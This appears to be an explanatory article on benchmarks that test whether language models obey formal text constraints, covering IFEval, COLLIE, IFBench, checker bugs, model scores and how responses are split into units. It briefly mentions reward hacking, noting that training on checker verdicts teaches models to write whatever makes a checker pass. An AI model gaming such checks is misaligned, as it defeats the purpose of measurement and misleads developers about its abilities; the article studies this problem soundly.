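# Constraint-following benchmarks for language models: checking generated text against formal rules

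## What a constraint-following benchmark is

A constraint-following benchmark tests whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, obey explicit rules about the text they write. Each prompt combines a task with one or more rules, such as a word limit, a required closing phrase or a ban on commas, and a computer program checks whether the output obeys them. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how precisely models follow instructions, and developers publish the scores when they release new models.

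### From prompt to verdict

In the prompt "Name three rivers in exactly eight words," naming three rivers is the *request*, the task the user wants done. "In exactly eight words" is a *constraint*, an explicit condition on the response that the user states in addition to the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

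Suppose a prompt asks for a sentence naming three rivers in eight words. One model answers "Three rivers are the Nile, Danube and Mekong." Another answers "Three rivers are the Nile, the Danube and the Mekong." A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is a program that takes a response and a constraint and returns pass or fail. A simple checker for this constraint splits the response at the spaces and checks whether there are eight pieces. The first answer has eight and passes, while the second has ten and fails. The constraint is *verifiable* because a program can check it without a human or model judging the text.

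The *level* of a constraint is the unit of text it applies to. Here the unit is the word, but other constraints apply to characters, sentences, paragraphs or whole passages. The *scope* is the part of the output the constraint covers, which here is the entire visible response.

The word counter checks only the number of words, so "I would rather not talk about rivers today" has eight words and passes, even though it names no rivers. *Response quality* is how well a response answers the request, and it is separate from whether the response satisfies the constraint.

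The checker can also be wrong about the constraint itself. "Three great rivers – the Nile, Danube and Mekong" has eight words, but a program that splits at spaces counts the dash as a ninth and fails the response. This is a *false fail*, in which the checker rejects a response that satisfies the constraint. In a *false pass*, the checker accepts a response that violates it. "Three great rivers are the Nile,Danube and Mekong" has nine words, but the program counts only eight because there is no space after the comma. Both bugs are easy to fix once someone notices them.

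A program cannot check every requirement. A reader has to decide, for example, whether an answer about rivers sounds friendly. Benchmark builders who need thousands of such decisions often use an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether a response meets a requirement or how good it is.

### Why researchers wanted programs to do the checking

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark IFEval, gives the best-known argument for programmatic checks. The argument starts with how vague ordinary instructions are. If a user asks for a funny tone, or for detailed reasoning that does not over-explain, two careful readers may disagree about whether the response complied.

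Human raters could decide such cases themselves, but they are slow and expensive, and a second laboratory with different raters may not get the same score. An LLM judge is cheaper, but it can make errors that don't show in the final score. For example, a judge that miscounts words will misreport whether another model kept to a word limit.

Zhou and colleagues restricted their test to constraints that a simple, deterministic program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words, putting the whole output in JSON (a standard format for structured data), or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Such a program needs very little computing power and always gives the same result for the same text and settings.

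Checking text with a deterministic program makes scores reproducible, but not necessarily correct. If the program contains a mistake, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong number. Limiting the test to constraints a program can check also mostly excludes tone, accuracy and clarity from what it measures. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concede in a footnote to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that software cannot easily verify every constraint users write, and that these evaluations keep to the variants someone can implement.

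Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically", because edge cases always remain. In their example, a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes the sentence in bold. Markdown, the plain-text formatting notation most chatbots use, marks bold text with asterisks. A program that compares the two strings character by character therefore finds no match and returns fail, although most readers would say the model had complied. IFEval's checkers allow for common variations of this sort, but only those the programmer anticipated.

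### From word lists to IFEval and its successors

Tests that require particular words in the output are older than today's chatbots. *CommonGen* (2019) gives a model a few everyday concepts and requires one simple sentence that describes a familiar scene and uses all of them. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), a paper on steering models towards required words, gives the example "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" for the set "dog, frisbee, catch, throw". CommonGen's rules permit inflected forms such as "throws" and "catches", so a program that searched for the exact words in the list would wrongly fail this sentence.

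In *COLLIE*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (July 2023) observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had little trouble writing a sentence around a few required words. So they built harder constraints, using a formal grammar to combine counts and positions at several levels of text. One prompt calls for a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math". Another calls for a paragraph of exactly four sentences, each with 10 to 15 words. The dataset has 2,080 such instances in 13 structures, and GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of them on average. It always succeeded when it had to begin a sentence with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when it had to end a sentence with one.

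COLLIE's prompts contain little besides the constraint. IFEval, which followed in November 2023, adds constraints to tasks a user might plausibly bring to a chatbot. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one IFEval prompt, for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. IFEval stores the settings the checker needs alongside the prompt, in this case the relation "at least" and the number 400.

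IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the total as 834 single constraints, or about one and a half per prompt. To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended randomly chosen constraints to basic tasks, had a language model pick out illogical combinations for removal and reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The constraints belong to 25 types in nine groups:

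| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Exactly N bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word N times |
| Length | 4 | At least, around or at most N words |
| Upper and lower case | 3 | The whole response in capital letters |
| Content markers | 2 | Add a postscript that opens with a given marker |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
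| Language | 1 | The whole response in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they thought them "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications". A type could therefore enter the benchmark purely because it was easy to check. For example, few users are likely to need a particular letter to appear a fixed number of times. An IFEval score thus covers both useful requests and ones that were merely convenient to check, and the paper does not give the proportions.

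In the first published results, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues reported in 2025 that many leading models scored above 80%, including models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. That leaves about 22 failures on 541 prompts, so even a handful of false fails would be a large share of the remaining recorded errors.

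Pyatkin and colleagues responded to the saturation with IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with up to two constraints each, drawn from 58 types that IFEval does not contain. One type requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. To check this, a program has to find the sentences and classify them, which takes more than splitting the text at spaces and counting the pieces.

Other groups have extended the method to new languages. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) covers French, Japanese and Spanish, with some constraints specific to each language, and *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indian languages. However, *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark for models that also take images, describes most verifiable sets as still centred on English. Language matters for the checkers as well as the models, because a rule that finds words by looking for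 spaces is of little use in Japanese or Chinese.

The number of constraints per prompt has grown too. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) puts between one and 20 in a prompt and has deterministic checkers for 22 of its 24 constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) goes up to 80. In its tasks, the model writes a whole document from an outline, and most tasks attach each constraint to a single section, so "write in German" may apply only to the history section. *LIFT* uses programs to check some constraints and an LLM judge for others, such as whether a section covers the content it should. Dong and colleagues surveyed 36 instruction-following benchmarks, some of which use programs, some judges and some both.

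### Who uses the scores

Model developers use constraint-following benchmarks to advertise. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a comparison that listed IFBench scores of 82.8 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 72.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the table on NVIDIA's page for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, IFBench is the only entry under "Instruction Following". A buyer who reads either table will probably assume the score measures how well the model does what people ask.

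Public comparison sites also publish benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), one of the most widely used, counted IFBench towards its overall index of model intelligence until June 2026, then removed it because the strongest models had become too hard to tell apart on it. The site still runs the test on new releases. The top three models on its November 2026 leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, scored 83.3%, 82.9% and 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 led the overall index in June but ranked some way down the IFBench table in Qwen's comparison. That model may be unusually poor at following constraints, or IFBench may measure something narrower than its label suggests, but the scores alone don't show which.

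Researchers also use the older benchmark, IFEval, as a routine check that a change to a model has done no harm. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* tries to make models write faster by predicting several chunks of text at once, and uses IFEval to measure the effect on instruction following. Its new method beat ordinary text generation by 2.22 percentage points on the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied, a difference of 12 prompts out of 541. With a margin this small, a checker that mishandles one common formatting pattern could produce or hide the difference if one model uses that pattern more than the other.

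The checkers are also used in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program's pass-or-fail result serves as the reward, so the model learns to write whatever makes the program return pass. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains on 56,339 prompts whose constraints come from IFEval's 25 types, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists instruction following among the skills in its RLVR stage. Checker errors then distort training as well as measurement, by rewarding outputs that break a constraint or discouraging outputs that satisfy it.

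All of these uses assume that a program can settle whether a text follows an instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) says of an instruction to write fewer than 400 words that "a word counter settles the question". This is often true, but the word counter in the river example gave one wrong verdict because of a dash and another because of a missing space, even though an eight-word constraint is about as simple as constraints get.

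## Writing a constraint as a formal rule that can be satisfied

Before a program can check a constraint, someone has to rewrite it as a formal rule with explicit units, numbers and comparisons. For example, "a short paragraph of medium-length sentences" could become "four sentences of 10 to 15 words each". The rule has to match the instruction the model reads, and at least one sensible text has to satisfy it. Otherwise even a checker without bugs will produce misleading scores.

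### COLLIE's grammar

COLLIE has an unusually complete notation for such rules. Yao and colleagues began with the observation that many constraints on text either count something or fix what stands at a particular position. Even "include the word beach" is a count, because it means that "beach" occurs more than zero times. From this they built a *grammar*, a short list of rewriting rules that generates every constraint the notation can express:

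```
S → (level(ξ) = ℓ) ∧ M
M → C  |  C ∧ M  |  C ∨ M
C → count(T, ℓ, v_str or ℓ′) ⊕ v_num  |  pos(T, ℓ, v_num) ∘ v_str
T → ξ  |  pos(T, ℓ, v_num)
ℓ → char  |  word  |  sentence  |  paragraph  |  passage
⊕ → =  |  ≠  |  >  |  <  |  ≤  |  ≥
∘ → =  |  ≠
```

An arrow means "can take the form", and a vertical bar separates alternatives. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for the whole text the model writes, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A v_str is any string of characters, a v_num is any whole number, and ℓ′ is a second level. A full specification S consists of the kind of text the model should produce, such as a sentence or a paragraph, and M, which is either one base constraint C or several joined by "and" or "or".

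Count constraints come in two forms. The last argument can be a string, as in `count(T, word, "happy") ≤ 3`, which allows the text T to contain "happy" at most three times. It can also be a level of text, as in `count(T, char, sentence) = 50`, which requires each sentence of T to have exactly 50 characters. The formula has no symbol for "each", but the rule applies to every sentence, so one sentence of 51 characters makes the text fail.

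A position constraint picks out one unit by its number and compares it with a string. The rule `pos(T, word, 3) = "happy"` requires the third word to be "happy". Negative numbers count from the end, so -1 means the last unit.

Positions can also nest, because the T inside a constraint may itself be a position. "The last sentence of the third paragraph" becomes `pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, -1)`. To evaluate this, a program splits the text into paragraphs, takes the third, splits that into sentences and takes the last. Nesting can also restrict a constraint to part of the text. For example, `count(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), word, sentence) ≤ 12` limits sentence length only in the third paragraph.

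COLLIE's grammar has no direct way to express "every sentence begins with 'soft'" when the number of sentences is open, because a position constraint needs a number. COLLIE's table of constraints writes out this rule only for sentences 1 and 2, presumably as an abbreviation. A program that checked only those two sentences would pass a paragraph whose third sentence began with "hard". The grammar also does not cover grammatical categories or sentiment, which Yao and colleagues left for later extensions. It includes "or", but none of the 13 structures in the dataset uses it.

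### Translating an instruction step by step

One of those structures corresponds to the instruction "a paragraph with exactly 4 sentences, each with 10 to 15 words". The translation starts with the kind of text, written as `level(ξ) = paragraph`. "Exactly 4 sentences" becomes `count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 4`, where `count` gives the number of sentences in the paragraph.

"Each with 10 to 15 words" takes two constraints, because the grammar has no symbol for "between". The lower end is `count(ξ, word, sentence) ≥ 10` and the upper end is `count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ 15`. Joining everything with "and" gives the full rule:

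```
level(ξ) = paragraph
∧ count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 4
∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) ≥ 10
∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ 15
```

If every sentence must have 10 to 15 words, a paragraph with sentences of 12, 15, 10 and 16 words fails because its last sentence is one word too long. The 10-word and 15-word sentences pass only because the formal rule includes both ends of the range. Most readers would agree with that choice, but the instruction doesn't specify it. The rule also doesn't define a word or a sentence, so the counts depend on the program that splits the text.

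### Triplets and templates

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different notation. Each rule has three parts: a *procedure* that locates the text to check, a *relation* that specifies the comparison, and a *value* to compare the text with. The procedure is a path through the levels of the text, and each step pairs a level with a symbol. `@3` selects the third unit, `@-1` the last, and `@` alone all of them. `!3` selects everything before the third unit, `$3` everything after it, and `%` the text between units, while `#` counts units.

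A rule requiring "I sit." as the last sentence of the third paragraph has the path `paragraph @3`, `sentence @-1`, the relation `equal` and the value "I sit." The levels include some that COLLIE lacks, such as lines, bullet points, punctuation marks and custom search patterns. A bare `@` also provides the "every" that COLLIE lacks for positions. The path `sentence @`, `word @1` covers the first word of each sentence, and the rule fails if any of those words is wrong.

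IFEval has no grammar. Each of its constraint types is a fixed template with blanks, such as a word and the number of times it should appear, and has its own checking code. The three approaches handle the same constraints quite differently:

| Constraint | COLLIE | LexInstructEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 sentences | `count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 4` | `sentence #`, `=`, `4` | Only "at least", "around" or "at most" N |
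| At least 10 words in each sentence | `count(ξ, word, sentence) ≥ 10` | `sentence @`, `word #`, `>=`, `10` | No template |
| Third paragraph begins with "soft" | `pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), word, 1) = "soft"` | `paragraph @3`, `word @1`, `equal`, `soft` | One template, which also fixes the number of paragraphs |
| Whole output in JSON | No rule | No rule | One template |

With a grammar, a benchmark builder can combine existing parts into thousands of new constraints without writing new checking code. Each template needs its own code, but that code can test anything a programmer can implement, including whether the output is valid JSON or repeats the user's request word for word. A grammar is probably the better starting point for a builder who mainly wants harder combinations of counts and positions, but covering the formatting rules that software developers give to models will require templates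 as well.

A flexible notation can also produce nonsense, such as a rule that requires the text of a sentence to be greater than 5. Ren and colleagues prevent this by allowing numerical relations only after `#`. They also remove duplicates, so their system permits "sentence 1 starts with X" but not the equivalent, more complicated "everything before sentence 5 starts with X".

### When the rule and the wording disagree

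The model never sees the formula. It reads an instruction in ordinary language, and the score is meaningful only if the two agree.

COLLIE and LexInstructEval generate the wording of each instruction from its formal rule. COLLIE's program breaks the formula into base constraints, writes a stock phrase for each and joins the phrases together. LexInstructEval has a template for each combination of parts, and a language model and then human annotators review the result. This keeps the wording close to the rule, but the prompts can be clumsy, as in "exactly 2 character 'v'", so COLLIE can optionally have a language model polish them.

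Zhou and colleagues had a model reword IFEval's prompts to vary their phrasing. If every prompt uses the same phrasing, nobody can tell whether a model is good at following the constraint or merely used to the phrase. But rewording can also change a prompt's meaning, and some faulty prompts remained after hand-editing.

One instruction in the COLLIE paper differs slightly from its formal rule. The table of structures pairs "each word less than six characters" with `count(ξ, char, word) ≤ 6`. The word "garden" has six letters, so it satisfies the rule but breaks the instruction. The check would therefore wrongly pass any otherwise correct response that contains a six-letter word. The rule should have used `< 6`, or the instruction should have been "at most six".

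The mistake seems to affect only the table, which shows simplified examples. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt of this type from the dataset, and its wording, "all words having at most 7 characters", fits a rule with `≤`. However, a checker copied from the table would still contain the error.

How much such an error matters depends on how often responses land exactly on the boundary. Six-letter words are common in English, so confusing "less than six" with "at most six" could change many verdicts. A sample prompt in the IFEval paper has the limit "less than 487 words", while the paper's list of templates uses "at most". Few responses will have exactly 487 words, so a mix-up there would rarely change a verdict. A simple precaution is to write three test texts for every numerical rule, one just below the limit, one exactly on it and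 one just above, and compare the program's verdicts with a plain reading of the instruction.

A formula and its English wording can differ in which characters they cover. In COLLIE, Yao and colleagues translate `pos(T, char, -1) ≠ x` as a ban on "x" as the last letter. That works for a single word, but if T is the sentence "She packed the box.", the last character is a full stop, so the rule passes even though the last letter is an "x". In another COLLIE structure, the formula leaves open whether spaces count as characters, but the prompt for a sentence of exactly 82 characters includes an instruction to count them.

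COLLIE's grammar does not require words to be real, although a user who asks for a ten-letter word surely expects a real one. When a constraint required particular letters at particular positions, GPT-4 sometimes invented words such as "coordinasor". Yao and colleagues checked the words separately against an English word list.

### Choosing values that a response can meet

A rule with blanks needs values, and values chosen at random often produce a constraint that is impossible or unrealistic. Yao and colleagues give an example of each. No grammatical English sentence has two words and begins with "The", and although a sentence of 1,928 words is possible, hardly anyone would write one. A benchmark full of such prompts would record failures that reveal little about the models.

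COLLIE takes its constraint values from existing text. Its builders sampled 300 documents each from Wikipedia, news articles from 2017 to 2019, and the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg. A program split the documents into paragraphs and sentences, discarded captions, web addresses and copyright notices, and recorded the values each remaining piece satisfied. For example, an 18-word sentence with "Glasgow" fourth, "in" eighth and "and" eleventh could become a prompt asking for a sentence with those properties. The original sentence proves that a natural solution exists, and it also serves as a test case because the checker should pass it.

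For each structure and collection, the researchers kept up to 100 sets of values and inspected five by hand. They also manually filtered the examples for three of the paragraph and passage structures. The method guarantees that each constraint has a natural solution, but the request itself can still be unnatural. For example, one prompt requires a passage whose four paragraphs end with four given sentences about a property company, including "An investment in GPT yields 6.6 percent". Google's safety filter blocked that prompt when the researchers sent it to PaLM 2.

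Corpus text helps less when constraints are unusual or come with a separate task, as in IFEval. The main danger there is that constraints conflict. Zhou and colleagues used a filter meant to catch illogical prompts, such as one asking for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. But five paragraphs of three words each would satisfy both constraints, so the filtering depended partly on what seemed reasonable, and another team might have kept some of the prompts.

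Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints, which a program checks before combining constraints in the training data. For the test prompts, human annotators checked that each constraint suited its task, since a constraint about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

A list of conflicting pairs cannot catch every impossible combination of constraints. Suppose a prompt requires exactly three sentences, at most ten words per sentence and at least 40 words in total. Any two of these constraints can be met together, but all three cannot, because three sentences of ten words allow at most 30 words. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) uses a program that combines a list of forbidden pairs with arithmetic on the chosen values and checks of how one constraint affects others. The program rejected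 about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve.

Because of this filtering, a constraint that conflicts with many others rarely appears in a set of twelve, so long prompts test a different mix of constraints from short ones. Vasileva checked whether the longer prompts contained harder constraints and found no significant difference in average difficulty.

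Compatible constraints can still make an odd task. In one of Vasileva's examples, the model has to write about renewable energy without using the letter "e", which rules out both words of the topic and "the". The benchmark itself bans only letters that rank between fifth and fifteenth in frequency.

The range of values a benchmark uses can also favour particular models. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, among other constraints, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the exact test range, and often better. A developer who knows the test range can therefore raise a model's score by training on it, without making the model better at the constraint in general.

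### What COLLIE found in 2023

Besides GPT-4, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B. All four scored below GPT-4's 50.9%, with Alpaca-7B lowest at 16.3%. The dataset has 1,132 constraints according to the paper's conclusion but 2,080 instances according to its abstract, so anyone comparing scores should check which set of prompts each team used.

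Most models could begin every sentence of a paragraph with a given word, but only GPT-4 had some success with the last letter, word or sentence. Every model struggled when the required item was in the middle, such as the third letter of a word or the seventh word of a sentence.

Models were also better at counting the characters in a word than those in a sentence. Exact counts were harder than ranges, and ranges were harder than a single upper or lower limit. But the tasks compared differed in more than one way. The exact-count task involved the characters in a sentence, while the range task involved the words in each sentence of a paragraph. Models may have failed the exact-count task more often because it was exact, because it concerned characters, or both.

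After a failed attempt, COLLIE can generate a message such as "you generate a word with 3 character 'v'", and the model tries again. GPT-4 improved considerably after one such message, then levelled off at 66% after three. It did roughly as well with no feedback and five independent attempts, if at least one success counts as a pass.

Models did about equally well on prompts whose values came from Wikipedia, news and books. Adding a worked example did not help. In a preliminary version of the dataset, GPT-4 scored 40.7% without an example and 39.4% with one. Yao and colleagues concluded that the models mostly understood the constraints but had trouble writing text that satisfied them.

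### Why models miscount

This is partly because language models read and write *model tokens* rather than letters. A token is a chunk of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model might receive "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able". Each chunk reaches the model as a number. The number for "believ" doesn't show that the chunk has six letters, so the model has to have learned this in training.

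To write a sentence of exactly 82 characters, a model has to account for the length of every token, keep a running total, and choose an ending that brings the total to 82. Grand and colleagues excluded COLLIE's single-word tasks from their experiments because tokens correspond so poorly to letters.

Tokens alone cannot explain these failures. Common English words are often single tokens, yet GPT-4o placed given words at given positions in only 3% of attempts. A model normally writes from left to right and cannot revise earlier words, so if the seventh word has to be "beach", the first six have to lead up to it. If the last word has to be "math", the model has to plan the end of the sentence before it gets there.

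Grand and colleagues also give good evidence that keeping count is a large part of the difficulty of writing to an exact length. In their system, for each task, GPT-4o writes a short program that controls how a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, generates text. The program can track how many characters remain, block tokens that would exceed the limit, and compare many drafts at once. The small model never produced a sentence of the exact length on its own, but with the program it succeeded 84% or 97% of the time, depending on the search method. GPT-4o writing unaided succeeded 7% of the time.

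However, an LLM judge rated the sentences written under program control as less coherent, at 6.7 to 7.0 out of 10, compared with 9.2 for the small model's unaided attempts. A program can easily force a sentence to end at a particular character, but making the sentence read well is harder.

*Reasoning models*, which generate a long working-out before they answer, have another way round the problem. They can draft a sentence, number its words, notice an error and start again before giving the final version. Grand and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the Wikipedia prompts in COLLIE:

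| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with an exact number of characters | 7% | 84% |
| Sentence with given words at given positions | 3% | 98% |
| Sentence with a minimum number of words and a maximum word length | 21% | 100% |
| Sentence containing given words | 96% | 100% |
| Paragraph in which every sentence starts with a given word | 96% | 100% |
| Paragraph of a given length that avoids certain words | 91% | 100% |
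| Paragraph with exactly N sentences and a range of words in each | 87% | 94% |
| Paragraph with minimum numbers of sentences and of words in each | 74% | 100% |
| Paragraph whose sentences end with given words | 51% | 83% |

GPT-4o's results do not follow the order that Yao and colleagues reported in 2023. It did better on the task with a word range than on the one with only minimum values, and it did badly on sentences with a maximum word length, although that task has only one-sided limits. Some results come from few prompts (18 for the paragraphs with minimum values), so the exact order is uncertain, but they give a builder reason not to assume that a one-sided limit is always easier than a range.

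### Recent scores and what is still difficult

Laboratories still publish COLLIE scores, which show the same gap between reasoning models and others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, reports 50.2% for GPT-4o, 65.8% for GPT-4.1 and 72.3% for GPT-4.5, compared with 95.3% for the reasoning model o1 and 98.7% for the smaller o3-mini. GPT-4o's score was almost the same as GPT-4's nearly two years earlier.

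By August 2025, the top scores were close to 100%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 99.0% and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, at 96.9%. On 2,080 instances, a score of 99% would leave about 21 failures, roughly as few as GPT-5 had on IFEval. But when ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, compared nine models in 2026, two scored only 77.3% and 79.8%, while the other seven scored above 91%.

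Reasoning models still failed many harder rules of this kind in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.4% on COLLIE but only 70.2% on LexInstructEval, the highest score of any model Ren and colleagues tested. On the instructions they graded as hard, it scored 49.8%. For both o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a level of nesting to an instruction usually lowered accuracy more than adding another simple instruction. A rule about "the second word of the last sentence of the third paragraph" was thus usually harder to follow than several separate rules about the whole text. Differences between the checkers may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks, but o3's steep drop on the hard instructions suggests that much of it comes from the harder rules.

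Adding constraints also makes a prompt harder to satisfy, even for more recent models. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. GPT-5.5, the best of them, satisfied 79.8% of the individual constraints and all the constraints in 64.2% of the prompts. Its success rate fell below half at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that a model's failures on different constraints were almost independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the individual chances. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy eight at once only about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Each added constraint reduced compliance with structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with vocabulary rules. The most fragile constraints were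 those a model has to track throughout the text.

Scores for some of the weaker models need to be interpreted carefully. Vasileva asked models to put their answers inside special tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of cases, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the program checked everything the model had written, which could include its intermediate work. GPT-5.5 used the tags at least 90% of the time, so missing tags can explain little of its decline.

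Asking models to plan before writing did not raise the number of constraints they could handle. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two.

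## Splitting a response into paragraphs, sentences, words and characters

For a rule such as "four sentences of 10 to 15 words each", the code that splits the response determines what counts as a sentence or a word. This code first selects the text to check, then divides it into paragraphs, sentences, words or characters, depending on the rule. Each step has several reasonable methods, and the same response can pass under one and fail under another.

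### Choosing the text to check

A model's raw output often contains more than its answer. The benchmark has to remove a reasoning model's working-out, because a user who asks for a reply without commas won't care about commas in the draft. *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to maths problems. Its scoring script looks for the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer and keeps only the answer. If it finds none, it checks the whole output, as Vasileva's program did when the tags were missing.

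If a model reaches the limit of 16,384 model tokens in the middle of its reasoning, it never writes the closing marker, and the script checks the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer. Several thousand words of reasoning will pass a minimum of 500 words and almost certainly fail a ban on commas.

Some providers return the reasoning separately, but a script can still save the wrong part of the response. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents WISE, a benchmark that puts the same constraint into different words. Its main test has 100 short questions, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The saved answers from two Gemini models averaged between two and four words, regardless of the required length, and about a tenth of those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were empty.

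Zhan and colleagues didn't keep the raw responses or the field that shows why each model stopped writing, so they couldn't rule out an extraction error and left both models out of their main comparisons. Hidden reasoning that used up most of the 120-token limit might also explain the short answers. The raw responses would probably have settled the question, so they are worth saving in full.

The visible answer can also include text that the user may not want to count. Suppose the prompt from the first section, which asks for three rivers in eight words, produces this:

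```
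## Rivers

The Nile, Danube and Mekong are three rivers.
```

The sentence has eight words. With the heading, a program that splits at spaces counts ten, because it treats the two hash signs as a word. WISE counts the complete visible output this way, including headings and formatting marks. This is sensible when the output goes straight into a form field with a fixed limit. For an essay, most people would leave the title out of the count. Either policy can work if the prompt states it clearly.

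Opening phrases raise the same problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Sure, here it is:", which adds four words. In one WISE experiment, fewer than 0.4% of answers began with a phrase such as "Here is" or "The answer is", so the problem may be minor for short factual questions.

Extra lines and formatting seem to matter more in longer answers. In *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Brazilian Portuguese prompts about literature. They scored each response as written, then scored it again, also accepting it if it passed with the first line, the last line or the Markdown removed. The second method raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 73.5% to 84.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86.0% to 93.0%, while GPT-5 mini stayed at 98.0%. Sabiazinho-4, a model specialised in Portuguese, stayed at 87.0%, so it ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5 only under the first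 method. Some of the gain may be spurious, since deleting a line can also bring an overlong answer under its limit.

Benchmark designers must also decide how to handle code blocks. In a side experiment with WISE, models had to return only JSON with certain keys, and the program tried to parse the complete output. With the plainest wording, DeepSeek Chat passed 70.7% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed. Most failures were outputs that the program couldn't parse. A likely cause is the code fence, the line of three backticks that chatbots often put before and after code. IFEval's JSON template allows these fences, and its checker removes them before parsing.

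A response cut off at the token limit may satisfy "at most 400 words" only because the model didn't finish, and it will fail any constraint on the closing phrase. Evaluators can count such responses as failures or regenerate them with a higher limit, but they should report how many there were.

### Paragraphs

Most chatbots separate paragraphs with a blank line, which is two newline characters in the raw text. News sites and word processors often use a single newline. For COLLIE, Yao and colleagues followed each source's convention. They split news articles at every newline, but split Wikipedia articles and Project Gutenberg books only at blank lines. In the books, they replaced single newlines with spaces.

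Splitting paragraphs at every newline works poorly for chatbot output, because every bullet point and every line of a poem then counts as a paragraph. In LexInstructEval, Ren and colleagues define a paragraph as a block of text set off by at least two newlines, and a line as text set off by one. A constraint on the third line of a poem then doesn't interfere with one on the number of stanzas.

Splitting a response at blank lines can miscount its paragraphs. A heading followed by a blank line counts as a paragraph, and so does a horizontal rule made of three hyphens. An essay with a title and four paragraphs is therefore counted as having five, and fails a requirement for exactly four. If an apparently blank line contains a stray space, a program that searches for two consecutive newlines won't find them and will merge the paragraphs on either side.

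IFEval avoids some of this ambiguity by prescribing how to separate paragraphs, but it does so in two ways. One template requires three asterisks between paragraphs, and the checker splits the text there. A program can do this easily, but few users would want asterisks between their paragraphs. Three asterisks also mark bold italics in Markdown, so if a phrase such as `***Note***` appears in the middle of a paragraph, the checker splits that paragraph into three.

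The other template requires two line breaks between paragraphs and a particular first word in one of them. Fu and colleagues reuse IFEval's code, and their copy includes the checker for this template, though they have disabled it. The checker splits the text at each pair of newlines and leaves empty pieces out of the paragraph count, but it keeps them in the list when it looks up a paragraph by number.

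If a model leaves three blank lines between its first and second paragraphs, the list contains the first paragraph, an empty piece and the second paragraph. The program correctly counts two paragraphs, but then it checks the second item, which is empty, and returns fail. The response has the right number of paragraphs and may well have the right first word. The programmer can prevent this false fail by deleting the empty pieces before numbering the rest.

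Removing Markdown before splitting the text can also cause errors. For example, a cleaning step that deletes asterisks will remove IFEval's paragraph dividers. It is safer to split the text first and clean the pieces afterwards.

### Sentences

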